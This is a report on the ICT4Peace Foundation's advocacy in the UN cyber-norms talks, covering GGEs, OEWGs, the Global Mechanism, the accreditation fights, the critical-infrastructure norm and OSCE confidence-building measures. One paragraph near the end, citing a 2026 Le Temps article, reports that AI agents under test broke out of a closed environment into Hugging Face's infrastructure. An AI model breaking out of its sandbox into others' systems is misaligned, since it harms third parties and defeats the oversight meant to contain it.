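# ICT4Peace Foundation and the UN Norms for State Behaviour in Cyberspace

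## What are the UN talks on cyber norms, and how does ICT4Peace take part?

The ICT4Peace Foundation is a non-governmental organisation in Geneva that works on the peaceful use of information and communications technologies (ICTs), the UN's term for computers, networks and the services that run on them. Since 2011 it has pressed governments to agree on limits to how they use these networks against each other. Governments negotiate such limits mainly at the United Nations in New York, where the General Assembly has assigned the subject to a series of temporary groups and, since 2026, to a permanent one. The foundation has no vote in these groups, but it writes papers, sends in submissions, and speaks where states allow it.

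### From a Russian initiative to a permanent forum

Russia brought the subject to the UN General Assembly in 1998. It has stayed on the agenda of the First Committee, which handles disarmament and international security, but for most of that time no standing body dealt with it. Paul Meyer (2026), a retired Canadian ambassador and senior adviser to ICT4Peace, describes in *Global Cyber Security* the two kinds of temporary group that did the work instead. A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) has about 15 to 25 members, nominated by governments. They meet behind closed doors, usually over a couple of years, and issue a report only if all of them agree. An Open-Ended Working Group (OEWG) also works by consensus, but any UN member state may join. A GGE can agree on wording more easily because it is small and closed, but most countries then have to decide whether to accept a text they did not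 help write. An OEWG lets every member state take part in the drafting, though the resulting language is usually blander.

The UN began setting up Groups of Governmental Experts (GGEs) in 2003, and the groups issued consensus reports in 2010, 2013 and 2015. By 2013 the experts had agreed that existing international law applies to cyberspace, and in 2015 they listed eleven norms of responsible state behaviour. The next group ended in 2017 without a report. Meyer (2021), in *ICT4Peace and the United Nations Open-Ended Working Group on International Cybersecurity*, attributes this mainly to a dispute over how the law applies, at a time of rising tension between the leading cyber powers.

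In 2018 the Assembly split the work between a further GGE, with 25 members, and the first OEWG. Both reached agreement in 2021. The OEWG adopted its report on 12 March, after dividing the text into a part that every state accepted and a Chair's summary for the rest. The Assembly had already created a second OEWG in December 2020, to run from 2021 to 2025, which seemed to many observers to prejudge the first group's findings. The second OEWG held eleven week-long sessions under Burhan Gafoor, Singapore's ambassador, and adopted its final report on 11 July 2025. Its main result was the Global Mechanism, a permanent forum that held its first substantive plenary from 20 to 24 July 2026.

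### The eleven norms and their force

The 2015 GGE report asks states to:

- cooperate to make the use of ICTs more stable and secure;
- weigh all the relevant information after an incident, including how hard attribution is (establishing who carried it out);
- not knowingly let anyone use their territory for internationally wrongful acts by means of ICTs;
- exchange information and help each other prosecute terrorist and criminal use of ICTs;
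- respect human rights online, including privacy and free expression;
- not damage critical infrastructure that serves the public, such as power, water and hospitals;
- protect their own critical infrastructure;
- answer requests for help from a state whose critical infrastructure is under attack;
- take reasonable steps to secure supply chains and stop the spread of malicious tools;
- encourage responsible reporting of vulnerabilities in software and equipment;
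- not harm another state's computer emergency response teams (CERTs), which respond first to an incident, and not use their own for attacks.

Three of the eleven norms are bans on the misuse of territory, damage to infrastructure and harm to CERTs. Most of the other eight are requests for states to cooperate or take care. Meyer's summaries also include a ban on using proxies among the eleven, but that ban is in the 2015 report's chapter on international law.

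"Voluntary" means that a norm creates no legal duty. A state that ignores one breaks a political promise, but it breaks the law only if the same act also violates a binding rule, such as the UN Charter's ban on the use of force. The infrastructure norm covers only damage that violates a state's obligations under international law. States still disagree about how that law applies in cyberspace, so they can also disagree about which damage the norm covers.

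In December 2015 the General Assembly adopted resolution 70/237 by consensus. It "calls upon Member States to be guided" by the experts' report. Until then the norms were the agreed view of a small group of experts. Afterwards it was hard for any UN member to say that it had never accepted them, although the resolution was a recommendation and left the norms non-binding. Neither OEWG added to the list of norms. Russia would prefer a treaty. At the July 2026 plenary its delegation stressed the need for legally binding agreements, according to *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026) by the National Association for International Information Security (NAIIS), a Russian NGO that itself campaigns for a UN convention.

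### The foundation and its 2014 papers

Most dates in the foundation's history come from its own publications. ICT4Peace traces its advocacy back to 2003, the year of the first World Summit on the Information Society, in Geneva. According to *A Role for Civil Society?* (Kavanagh and Stauffacher, 2014), the foundation itself dates from spring 2006. Its purpose was to promote a paragraph on using ICTs to prevent conflict, which the Swiss and Tunisian governments had proposed in 2004 and which went into the summit's Tunis Commitment of 2005. That paragraph concerned early warning, humanitarian aid and peacekeeping. The foundation turned to operations by one state against another's networks later. Daniel Stauffacher, its founder and president, dates its calls for UN negotiations to 2007. A dedicated programme on rights and security in cyberspace began in 2011, the year the foundation called for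 a code of conduct. Digital Watch's *ICT for Peace Foundation*, a profile on a digital-policy reference site, begins its account in that year.

A handful of people did the foundation's work on the talks. Stauffacher, a retired ambassador, co-wrote or edited many of the publications. He credits Meyer with nearly all the commentaries, submissions and statements in the foundation's collected papers on the first OEWG. Anne-Marie Buzatu, vice-president in 2022 and executive director by mid-2023, gave several of the foundation's statements to the second OEWG. The researcher Eneken Tikk edited a commentary on the eleven norms, published by the UN in 2017, and Camino Kavanagh co-wrote both of the 2014 papers in which the foundation argued for outside involvement.

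The first of these, the "Baseline Review of ICT-Related Processes and Events", by Kavanagh, Tim Maurer and Tikk (then Tikk-Ringas), grew out of the foundation's promise at a 2013 conference in Seoul to get information about cyber diplomacy to people outside the usual circle of countries. The review covers January 2011 to December 2013 and gives most of its space to international and regional security, with further parts on crime and terrorism and on governance, human rights and development. When ICT4Peace announced the review, it argued that these fields were converging after years of being handled by separate communities, which made wider agreements possible but also worse misunderstandings. The review also describes a deep split between states that want an open internet run from the bottom up and states that want a closed one under government control, though the second group would be unlikely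 to describe itself that way. A telecommunications conference in Dubai had confirmed this split in December 2012.

"A Role for Civil Society?" argued that NGOs belonged in the talks. Kavanagh and Stauffacher pointed to campaigners' role in the landmine and cluster munitions treaties, the technical knowledge of the people who keep networks running, and the legitimacy that outside involvement can lend an agreement. In support, they cited the 2013 GGE report's statement that cooperation would benefit from the "appropriate participation" of companies and civil society, but they admitted that nobody had settled who judges what is appropriate. They also conceded that NGOs had come to the subject late and that some of their involvement was unproductive.

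The treaty precedents don't fully support the paper's argument. Willing governments and campaigners made both treaties outside the UN's consensus bodies, so a reluctant power could not block them as it can in a GGE or an OEWG. The technical argument is stronger, since many of the teams that respond to network attacks work outside government.

### Working around a closed room, and inside an open one

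An NGO cannot attend a GGE, so it has to reach the experts some other way. Kavanagh and Stauffacher list the means:

- NGOs can ask for hearings with their government or parliament before and after a session.
- They can try for a place on a delegation. Estonia had taken a representative of an international think tank to the previous GGE, and South Korea had named a think-tank researcher and a law professor as advisers for the 2014 one.
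- They can meet the experts beforehand, as at a gathering that a Washington think tank, CSIS, organised in June 2014 just before the new GGE began.
- They can press for a formal advisory board, with members whom the UN Secretary-General would invite.

The foundation had used this kind of access when it supported the Swiss government before talks at the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe. Nearly all such access depends on a government's goodwill, and it leaves little public record, so any claim of influence on a GGE is hard to check.

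An OEWG is easier to follow. The chair of the first one, the Swiss ambassador Jürg Lauber, set up a website that carried submissions from both states and outsiders. ICT4Peace says it took part from the first day, as an NGO with consultative status at the UN's Economic and Social Council (ECOSOC). For the second OEWG, the foundation lists thirteen statements and submissions between December 2021 and July 2025, the last one made jointly with others. The United Nations' *List of non-governmental entities* (2025) for the final session includes ICT4Peace among its 104 names, which independently confirms that the foundation had access.

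### The fight over who gets in

ECOSOC status matters because organisations without it have to apply to take part, and an objection from a single state is enough to keep one out. Meyer writes that during both OEWGs, states could object anonymously and without giving a reason. Many applicants to the first OEWG were kept out this way. That group did hold a successful exchange with outside organisations in December 2019, but only as an "informal" meeting, separate from the OEWG and chaired by someone from outside it. No non-governmental participants attended the group's final session. A few states arranged their own online consultations to make up for this, and Meyer thinks these probably put the Chair in a stronger position to issue his summary.

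The second OEWG admitted 54 of the 86 organisations that applied, in addition to 17 with ECOSOC status, according to CADE's *Results of the accreditation of stakeholders to the OEWG 2021-2025 raises concerns*. Those rejected included Microsoft, the London research institute Chatham House and FIRST, the global association of incident response teams. SC Media's *Major tech groups, nonprofits iced out of UN working group* cites a researcher at one of the rejected think tanks, who said Russia and Ukraine cast most of the vetoes. Russia mostly objected to American and other Western bodies, and Ukraine to those in Russia or close to it. A refusal could be temporary, since FIRST and Chatham House are both on the UN's list for July 2025.

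Near the end of the second OEWG, Canada and Chile tried to change the procedure for its successor. Their working paper, co-sponsored by 42 states, would have required an objecting state to give its reasons in a letter for publication, and would have let a majority vote settle any case on which states could not agree. On 3 July 2025, days before the final session, Gafoor held an informal dialogue with outside organisations. ICT4Peace's *Joint civil society statement at Chairʼs informal dialogue on July 3, 2025* (2025), made with FIRST, Global Partners Digital and others, thanked him for continuing to engage with them.

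States adopted something much weaker than the Canadian and Chilean proposal. Under the text published by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, ECOSOC-accredited organisations need only tell the Secretariat that they wish to take part. A single state can still block any other organisation by objecting. The objecting state must now identify itself to the Chair, but gives its reasons only "on a voluntary basis". The Chair passes on any information it receives, consults for up to three months, and can admit the organisation only by consensus, so the objecting state keeps its veto. Admitted organisations may attend plenaries, submit papers for the website, and speak in a dedicated session, and also after states if time and the Chair allow. Their contributions must be "apolitical".

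In January 2026 Meyer hoped that this limited transparency, which lets outsiders identify who objected, might deter arbitrary vetoes. States still objected to more than half of the applicants in the first round, though the counts differ. Hakmeh and Kaspar (2026), in *Blocking Experts Will Weaken the UN's New Cyber Rules*, count 50 of 92 applicants blocked, 43 of them by Russia, nearly always without a stated reason. Their own organisations were among the 50, but the *EU Statement* (2026) from the EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service, also reports objections to 43 of 70 applicants, including the EU's own security research institute.

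The objecting states have explained themselves mostly in general terms. Digital Watch's *UN kicks off Global Mechanism on ICT security, road ahead murky* recounts that Russia, at the Global Mechanism's organisational session in March 2026, insisted on a completely intergovernmental process with every decision made by consensus. NAIIS calls the Chair's wish to bring NGOs into the thematic groups "debatable" and adds that not all states support it. Russia's stated principle has some basis in the agreed text, which reserves negotiation and decisions to states. But it does not explain a selective veto, because accredited organisations have no part in decisions anyway and Russian organisations were accredited. NAIIS learned of its own approval on 1 June 2026, and the Moscow State Institute of International Relations used its four minutes at the July plenary to argue for binding agreements. Ukraine,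 on the opposing side, made choices in the second OEWG that look just as political.

It is uncertain whether ICT4Peace is accredited to the Global Mechanism, since there appears to be no public list for 2026. There is also no sign that it has spoken there. It was not among the fifteen organisations that spoke in the July stakeholder segment, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026). Its name is also missing from Global Partners Digital's *Joint Multistakeholder Statement on the Objections to the Participation of Stakeholders* (2026), which more than 30 organisations and experts signed that month. In July the newest item on ICT4Peace's page about its UN work was still Meyer's commentary from January. A veto is an unlikely explanation, because organisations with ECOSOC status do not go through the objection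 procedure. The procedure also does not cover the informal thematic groups, which meet for the first time from 7 to 11 December 2026.

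## What limits on offensive cyber operations has ICT4Peace asked for?

ICT4Peace's first proposal for limits on state cyber operations assumed that states would keep the option of attacking each other. *Getting Down to Business* (Stauffacher, Sibilia and Weekes, 2011) proposed a non-binding code of conduct for cyber conflicts, with do's and don'ts for governments in peace, in war and during peacekeeping. The code would also have covered private companies that take part in a conflict, and given states common definitions of terms such as "cyber espionage" and "cyber war". Riccardo Sibilia was then head of cyber threat analysis in the Swiss armed forces, and Barbara Weekes ran the Geneva Security Forum. The three had first called for a code in a Swiss newspaper in July 2011, and the paper followed in December.

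The three authors dismissed a "demilitarized cyberspace" as unrealistic because humanity has never completely disarmed in any other domain. They also saw serious flaws in arms control. Almost anything that could count as a weapon in cyberspace also has a legitimate use, states can develop malware in secret, and nobody knows how to negotiate with the non-state groups that have malware. They therefore wanted to regulate what states do with these tools rather than the tools themselves.

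They argued that even a voluntary code would fail if it ruled out "the freedom to attack, for purposes of national security", and quoted Article 51 of the UN Charter, on self-defence, in support. But Article 51 concerns the response to an armed attack, which is much narrower than national security. They used Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, to show how a state can pursue its aims with little risk of war while attribution is uncertain. Stuxnet is hard to describe as a response to an armed attack, so a code that allowed it would permit much more than self-defence.

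The paper still proposed putting some targets off limits. Pairs of governments would conclude "attack limitation" agreements, sector by sector, to protect key installations. The paper also quoted Michael Hayden, a former head of the CIA, who had suggested that the G8 or G20 could treat break-ins to financial networks as something nobody should use, like chemical weapons. Two rivals could make a bilateral agreement without first settling how international law applies to everything else. But it would do little to protect third countries, and malware can spread to them.

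In September 2011, China, Russia, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan proposed their own code as a possible General Assembly resolution. According to Digital Watch's *International code of conduct for information security (proposal)* (2011), its purpose was to ensure that states use ICTs "solely" for social and economic development and people's well-being. Taken literally, that rules out military use, which is close to the demilitarised cyberspace that Stauffacher and colleagues had given up on. They listed the four states' text, without criticising it, among the UN developments that might feed into their own code, but they warned that some governments start from "freedom of information" and others from "control of information". Neither code became a UN agreement. After the 2015 GGE listed its eleven norms, ICT4Peace turned to getting states to implement them.

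### A commentary on the norms

Each of the eleven norms is only a sentence or two long, and the GGE that ended in 2017 without a report left no guidance on how to apply them. Leiden University's Program for Cyber Norms ran an open consultation to fill this gap, with ICT4Peace as its partner. ICT4Peace dates the joint launch to June 2016 on one of its pages and to July 2017 on another. The later date fits better with Leiden University's account. *Open Consultation on UN GGE 2015 Norm Proposals* describes a first year of talks with academics linked to the GGE, and lists ICT4Peace as a partner only from June 2017, when the organisers opened the consultation to everyone.

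The UN's disarmament office published the result on 29 December 2017 as Tikk, Homburger and colleagues (2017), *Voluntary, Non-Binding Norms for Responsible State Behaviour*. More than 40 scholars and experts contributed. Each chapter compares one norm with earlier GGE reports and government submissions, traces the discussion, and ends with proposals for implementing the norm. Most of the contributors, as Tikk acknowledges in the preface, had never been involved with a GGE, so they took the experts' wording at face value. Tikk offers the book as an invitation to exchange views, "not as an authoritative document". The 2021 GGE later issued the official guidance.

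The organisers assigned the norm against attacking critical infrastructure to the working group on "internationally wrongful acts", together with the norm on misuse of territory. A different group handled the two norms on protecting infrastructure and helping other states to protect theirs. The organisers and contributors therefore approached the ban on attacks mainly as a question of what the law forbids. In a paper published during the consultation, ICT4Peace (2017) also pointed out that the GGE reports do not clearly define critical infrastructure.

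### Seven priorities, not all from the list

In August 2019 ICT4Peace sent the first OEWG a list of seven norms that it thought deserved priority. In a statement to the group's opening session that September, which Meyer reprints, the foundation called them seven "of the eleven", but comparing the list with the 2015 GGE report shows that this is not quite right.

| ICT4Peace's priority | Closest text in the 2015 report |
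|---|---|
| No attacks on critical infrastructure, and a common understanding of what it is | One of the eleven norms, but with a legal condition and no definition |
| No attacks on CERTs | One of the eleven |
| No use of CERTs in offensive operations | Part of the same norm |
| No use of proxies in offensive operations | Not among the eleven; the chapter on international law bans proxies for internationally wrongful acts |
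| Prevention or prosecution of malicious activity from a state's own territory | Weaker: states should not knowingly allow wrongful acts, and should consider how to cooperate on prosecution |
| Responsible disclosure of vulnerabilities, with transparent policies for handling them | Weaker: states should encourage reporting and share remedies |
| Transparency about policy and doctrine for offensive operations | Not among the eleven |

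The August submission more carefully attributed the seven to "the UN GGE processes" in general. That is correct for proxies but a stretch for doctrine, because the 2015 report's chapter on confidence-building encourages states to share their ICT security strategies but does not mention offensive operations. Diplomats who know the text can easily dismiss a request based on promises their states never made. The request itself is sensible, because outsiders can hardly judge whether a state respects the infrastructure norm if they don't know what its forces are allowed to do.

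The foundation asked for more on territory than states have since been able to agree on. The second OEWG remained divided over whether diligence about one's own territory is a legal duty or a voluntary expectation, according to Kastelic (2026) in *Rules, norms and principles of responsible State behaviour*, a chapter from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. The Netherlands and Iran both considered it a legal duty, while Israel and Portugal considered it voluntary.

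ICT4Peace also asked for export controls on surveillance equipment that governments use against individuals. Britain, Canada, France and Switzerland later moved in a similar direction at the second OEWG, where they proposed guidance to encourage national measures against the spread of commercial hacking tools, as Kastelic recounts. The foundation suggested leaving disinformation and hate speech to other forums, because those topics could complicate the group's work.

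### The Call to Governments

The foundation put the critical-infrastructure norm above all the others. In October 2019 it published ICT4Peace's *Critical Infrastructure and Offensive Cyber Operations* (2019), subtitled "A Call to Governments". The norm's wording has four parts that matter here:

- the conduct: a state "should not conduct or knowingly support ICT activity" of a certain kind;
- the legal condition: the activity must be "contrary to its obligations under international law";
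- damage: the activity "intentionally damages critical infrastructure";
- loss of service: as an alternative to damage, it "otherwise impairs the use and operation" of such infrastructure "to provide services to the public".

The foundation asked governments, especially those with offensive capabilities, to "publicly confirm that they will respect the norm". It argued that water treatment, electricity, transport and finance increasingly depend on vulnerable computer systems, and that states and others had already damaged some of them. Governments with offensive capabilities said their operations were lawful, but nobody had settled what the law requires. The foundation argued that this made political promises of restraint more important, and that the norm would stay fragile until states publicly committed to it.

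ICT4Peace wanted a political commitment to make up for unclear law, but the norm's legal condition depends on that same unsettled law. *The future of international law in cyberspace needs more diverse voices* (Khotcholava, 2026) counts only 37 states that have published positions on how international law applies in cyberspace, so most governments could make the pledge without having said which operations they consider unlawful.

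The pledge is also ambiguous, because the foundation paraphrases the norm as one "prohibiting cyber operations directed at critical infrastructure" and leaves out the legal condition. A government could promise to respect the norm, meaning the UN's text, and give up nothing it believes to be lawful, while the foundation understood the promise as an unconditional ban.

ICT4Peace later made clear that it wanted an unconditional prohibition. The October text, which ICT4Peace reissued on the 29th, does not contain the words "at all times", but Meyer used them when he presented the Call to diplomats in New York on 2 December 2019. In *Disconnects in state cyber behaviour*, a 2020 ICT4Peace post, he explained that some states were distinguishing between peacetime and wartime conduct, and that the foundation wanted them to recognise "a permanent and comprehensive prohibition". UNIDIR's Cyber Policy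 Portal, a database of policy documents, contains some evidence of that distinction in a declaration supporting voluntary norms "during peacetime".

It is unclear whether any government made the pledge. The foundation repeated its request in at least five statements and papers between December 2019 and December 2020, and none of them names a government that had agreed. States did reaffirm the norm collectively. The first OEWG's 2021 report repeats it word for word, and Meyer asked whether "sheer repetition" would make anyone respect it more. One could ask the same about the Call. An individual pledge would have had one advantage over a collective text, because critics could quote a government's own words back at it. But it has been easy for states to declare general support for the norms. According to Kastelic, no state is on record as opposing them. Russia even submitted a review of how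 its legislation complies with them, while other delegations cited wartime operations as examples of states ignoring them.

### Malware that nobody has triggered

If a state plants malware in another country's power grid and leaves it dormant, the grid is undamaged and the public still gets its electricity. On its plain wording, the norm does not apply, even if the break-in was unlawful for another reason, such as a violation of sovereignty.

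The foundation disagrees. In a 2019 statement about alleged operations of this kind, ICT4Peace said that installing malware in civilian power grids "is contrary to the norm". It then urged states to refrain from actions that "aim to damage or disrupt" infrastructure, which shifts the test from an operation's effects to its purpose.

There are good reasons for such a rule. The foundation's 2011 paper quoted former White House security official Richard Clarke's warning that states were planting "logic bombs" in each other's infrastructure and could start a cyber war by accident. A government that finds such code cannot know whether an attack is coming. It also can't easily tell whether the code is meant for attack or for spying, since both need the same access, and the eleven norms do not ban espionage. To cover dormant malware, states would need new wording, perhaps a ban on any covert access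 to a power grid's control systems.

Some states would resist this on the ground that only the use of offensive tools is a problem, not their possession. Meyer reports that several governments made this argument in the first OEWG to keep criticism of "offensive cyber capabilities" and of the "militarization" of cyberspace out of its report. The text they adopted, available on the Cyber Policy Portal, describes the concern as the misuse of technologies, not the technologies themselves. Meyer found the result bland, although the foundation's own 2011 argument about dual-use tools supports much the same conclusion. A government could hold this view and still accept a ban on planting dormant malware. Keeping code on a military's own servers is only possession, but somebody has to break into a foreign grid to plant it there, and that is already a use.

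### A power grid in wartime

In an armed conflict, international humanitarian law allows attacks on military objectives, which are things that contribute effectively to the enemy's military action and whose destruction or neutralisation brings a definite military advantage. A power grid that supplies air defences can qualify. The attacker must still take precautions, and must not attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive relative to the military gain.

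The norm does not forbid a cyber attack that meets these conditions if the state carrying it out is lawfully defending itself, because such an attack is not contrary to international law. The first OEWG's report supports this reading, since norms are not meant to prohibit action "otherwise consistent with international law", according to the text on the Cyber Policy Portal. An aggressor has a weaker case, because its use of force violates the UN Charter even if it picks its targets carefully.

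Meyer defended "at all times" by pointing out that the 2015 experts had not limited their norm to peacetime. He was right, and the governments that cited wartime operations as breaches evidently agree. But the norm's legal condition also applies in war. When ICT4Peace asserted that civilian power grids "are not legitimate military targets", it did not address the difficult case of a grid that serves the army as well as the public.

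Under an absolute ban on cyber attacks, a state under attack could still lawfully bomb a substation, but it would break its pledge if it used malware to switch the same substation off for an hour, even though the malware might hurt far fewer people. The foundation's best reply is that malware is hard to contain. Meyer gave the example of NotPetya, a 2017 attack on Ukraine that caused heavy losses at companies far away. This argument is strong against self-spreading malware but weaker against an operation built for a single control system.

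States do not agree on the law that would apply to such a case. During the first OEWG, some objected to any mention of humanitarian law because that law presupposes an armed conflict, which they thought should never happen in cyberspace. The International Committee of the Red Cross proposed text affirming that humanitarian law applies and stating that this does not legitimise cyber warfare, but states rejected it.

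Where humanitarian law does apply, it protects some kinds of infrastructure more than others. *Scenario 29*, from CCDCOE, a NATO-affiliated research centre in Estonia, examines cyber operations against a water supply that soldiers and civilians share, and considers the special protection given to water facilities. Ordinary power stations have no equivalent protection. Agreements to protect particular sectors in wartime, as in the 2011 paper, look more attainable than a promise to spare all infrastructure.

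### Hospitals and nuclear weapons

By 2020, however, the foundation had become wary of singling out sectors. Attacks on hospitals during the COVID-19 pandemic drew wide condemnation, but few of the official statements mentioned the norm protecting all critical infrastructure. In *It is more than a question of health*, published that November, Meyer warned that states might feel free to "cherry-pick" which foreign infrastructure to spare. He did not want the norm to shrink to "those elements with a medical logo on them". A month later the foundation told the OEWG's Chair that a short list of sectors could make the others look like legitimate targets, and that the report should either list more sectors or use only the general term.

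In their 2021 report, states affirmed the need to protect all critical infrastructure and also singled out health care, which is hardly the erosion that Meyer feared. The general term "critical infrastructure" needs a definition in a way that "hospital" does not. According to Digital Watch's *UN Cyber Norm F*, the 2021 GGE left each state to determine what counts as critical within its jurisdiction. A government can therefore include almost anything, and an attacker may not know what the target state has designated. ICT4Peace had asked for a common understanding, but in the second OEWG states were still proposing different candidates, including election systems, civil aviation and the core technical infrastructure of the internet.

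In December 2019 ICT4Peace's Meyer told diplomats to concentrate on existing norms instead of adding more, but said that a ban on cyber operations against nuclear weapon complexes might be a worthwhile exception. The infrastructure norm already covers civilian nuclear plants, but not weapons facilities, because they provide no service to the public. Meyer cited papers by the think tanks Chatham House and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, and experts who were calling for such a ban.

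The case for this ban differs from the one for protecting hospitals. A government that finds an intruder in the systems controlling its nuclear weapons may fear that an enemy is about to disable them, and may be tempted to use them first. Every nuclear power has an interest in avoiding that. Spying is again the difficulty, because an intruder who only wants information can cause the same alarm. To be of much use, a ban would have to cover all access, which intelligence agencies would be reluctant to give up. Neither OEWG adopted the ban.

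### Extending the norms to AI

In its August 2019 submission, ICT4Peace also asked states to extend the norms to artificial intelligence, which it expected to worsen the problems with state cyber operations. It suggested that the OEWG could borrow from the UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapons, but it drafted no wording. Several governments, including Bangladesh and South Africa, later raised new norms on AI in the second OEWG, without success. In its final report of July 2025, the group acknowledged a need to ensure the safety and security of AI systems and their training data, according to a summary by IISD, a Canadian research institute. This language covers protecting AI from attackers and does not limit how a state may use AI to attack.

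*From Cyberspace to AI* (Lopez Conte, 2026), which UNIDIR published in September, treats the cyber norms as a model to adapt for military AI. It looks for lessons from the cyber talks that could help future discussions, for example on accountability and confidence-building. This project is broader than the one ICT4Peace proposed in 2019, because military AI includes much that has nothing to do with computer networks.

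The foundation's attention has shifted to the dangers of AI systems themselves. By November 2026, most items on *Norms of Responsible Behaviour and Confidence Building Measures (CBMs) for the Cyberspace*, a news page of ICT4Peace's cyber norms programme, were about AI. Stauffacher wrote in the *Neue Zürcher Zeitung* in September about extreme AI risks and Switzerland's role in dealing with them, and spoke about the same risks in Wuzhen on 4 November at the invitation of China's internet regulator. In both, he looked ahead to an AI summit in Geneva in 2027.

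Stauffacher opened an article for *Le Temps* with an incident from the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents, under test in a closed environment, broke into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The critical-infrastructure norm would not cover such a case even if the target had been a power grid, because it applies only to activity that a state conducts or knowingly supports. The norm on territory would not help much either, since a government cannot knowingly allow something even the developer did not expect.

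## What has ICT4Peace done on confidence-building and regional training?

GPPi, a research institute in Berlin, describes confidence-building measures (CBMs) as government actions that make conflict less likely and prevent misperceptions and accidental escalation. They complement norms because states that follow every norm can still misread each other. ICT4Peace held an expert workshop on CBMs in 2013 and began teaching them to diplomats in 2014.

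### How a measure works

Suppose a power company's control room goes dark at two in the morning, during a border dispute. The company finds traffic in its logs from servers in the neighbouring state. The neighbour's army may be responsible, or criminals who rented the servers, or the traffic may be harmless and the cause a bad software update. If the government knows nobody to ask in the neighbouring state, it may have to go through an embassy and wait until morning. Meanwhile its generals plan for the worst, and the neighbour may notice and do the same.

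A contact point shortens the wait because the first state's incident team can call a duty officer in the neighbouring state, whose number both governments keep up to date. An agreed message template also makes the request harder to misread. It could have fields for the time of the failure, the server addresses, the help wanted and the deadline, and a statement that the request is not an accusation. The neighbour's technicians can then check the servers, find that someone rented them with a stolen card, and shut them down.

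This arrangement doesn't guarantee an honest answer, because if the army did cause the failure, the duty officer may not know or may lie. The arrangement works best when neither government wants a crisis.

A norm covers the attack itself. If the army unlawfully sabotaged the power company, it broke the norm on critical infrastructure, even if someone answered the phone quickly. If the cause was a bad update and the duty officer ignored the call, the neighbour neglected a confidence-building measure but did not attack anyone.

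### The Zurich list

ICT4Peace held its workshop at ETH Zurich on 20 and 21 June 2013. *Confidence Building Measures and International Cyber Security* (Stauffacher and Kavanagh, 2013) lists 20 participants. They included officials from Switzerland, Britain and Norway, and a cyber security officer from the Secretariat of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), whose 57 member states include Russia and the United States. Most of the others were researchers or the foundation's own advisers. Nobody on the list came from a Russian or Chinese institution, so people from broadly friendly countries were drafting measures for use between rivals. Earlier the same week, the United States and Russia had themselves announced a secure line between the White House and the Kremlin for cyber incidents, as GPPi recounts.

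The workshop produced 59 proposals, many of which overlap, under four headings:

- **Transparency:** states would discuss their policies, budgets and doctrine for offensive cyber operations, explain their "red lines" and observe each other's exercises. Six further proposals concern monitoring.
- **Cooperation:** states would exchange terminology and contact lists, investigate incidents together and help developing countries to build response teams.
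- **Communication:** states would consult regularly and set up channels and crisis procedures for incidents too serious for technical teams alone.
- **Restraint:** states would take critical infrastructure off their target lists, limit military intrusions to spying, keep offensive operations out of third countries during a crisis and curb the use of proxies.

The proposals on restraint resemble norms because they limit what a state may do to others. Stauffacher and Kavanagh saw the other measures as steps towards such limits, and possibly towards binding agreements.

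Workshop participants thought compliance would be hard to verify. Anyone can check whether a state has published a cyber strategy, but it is hard to tell whether the strategy is a smokescreen. An absence of attacks on hospitals or banks could suggest compliance, but after an attack it might be impossible to tell whether a party to the agreement was responsible. Participants suggested joint forensic teams and random inspections by a third party, but warned that states would reject an agreement with too many such demands. States also accept monitoring more readily as relations improve, when they need it less. Participants therefore favoured transparency over monitoring. They expected restraint to be the hardest to agree on, though some wanted the leading cyber powers to start confidential talks about it immediately.

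### What the OSCE adopted

The OSCE agreed on eleven voluntary measures in December 2013 and five more in March 2016. The table compares the texts of OSCE (2013) and OSCE (2016) with the closest proposals from Zurich.

| OSCE measure | Nearest Zurich proposal | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Give national views on ICT threats | Joint threat assessments | Each OSCE state writes its own and decides how much to reveal |
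| 2. Help national bodies cooperate and exchange information | Exchanges about responsible bodies, malware and incidents | The OSCE text is more general |
| 3. Consult to reduce misperception and protect critical infrastructure | A channel for asking about suspicious incidents; consultations on threats | Close match |
| 4. Share information on steps to keep the internet open and secure | Measures to keep the internet stable in a crisis | The OSCE asks only for information |
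| 5. Use the OSCE for dialogue, good practice and capacity-building | Exchanges of good practice; capacity-building | Close match |
| 6. Have modern laws for cooperation against crime and terrorism | Help with legal frameworks | Loose match |
| 7. Share national strategies, policies and structures | Consultations on policies, budgets and doctrine for offensive operations | The OSCE text omits budgets, doctrine and offensive operations |
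| 8. Name contact points and update them every year | Updated contacts at operational and political levels | Close match |
| 9. List national terms, with a glossary as the long-term aim | Common terminology | Close match |
| 10. Use OSCE channels to communicate about the measures | Channels for use during escalation | The OSCE text has a narrower purpose |
| 11. Hold at least three expert meetings a year | Regular exchanges of information | The OSCE text sets a minimum |
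| 12. Hold workshops, seminars and roundtables | Workshops and seminars | Close match |
| 13. Run activities that support protected communication channels | Crisis mechanisms, including hotlines | The OSCE text creates no new hotline |
| 14. Promote public-private partnerships | None listed, though the workshop wanted companies involved | Loose match |
| 15. Collaborate regionally to protect critical infrastructure | Joint crisis management; limits on targeting such infrastructure | The OSCE text has no limits on targeting |
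| 16. Encourage responsible reporting of vulnerabilities | Regulation of the black market in undisclosed software flaws | Same problem, different remedy |

Five of the sixteen are close matches. States left out the joint forensic teams, the outside inspections and the specific promises of restraint. They did say they would carry out the measures in line with international law, which was also on the Zurich list.

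These similarities are weak evidence of influence, because the OSCE started first. Its working group had been discussing measures since April 2012, according to OSCE (2014), and its chair circulated a consolidated list of proposals that July, eleven months before the workshop. The Zurich report notes that terminology, contact lists and consultations on threats were already under discussion at the OSCE. For those items, the OSCE more likely influenced the workshop than the reverse.

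ICT4Peace had better access to the OSCE after the first set of confidence-building measures was complete. Switzerland chaired the OSCE in 2014 and held a meeting in Vienna on 7 November about carrying out the eleven measures and developing more. According to ICT4Peace (2014), Stauffacher, Meyer, Tikk and Kavanagh took part, with people from other think tanks, universities and companies. Benno Laggner, a Swiss foreign ministry official who had been at the Zurich workshop, also spoke. In July 2015, eight months before the OSCE adopted the second set, the working group's American chair invited Stauffacher to address the participating states. The subject, according to ICT4Peace, was the foundation's work on cyber security, particularly its training for diplomats.

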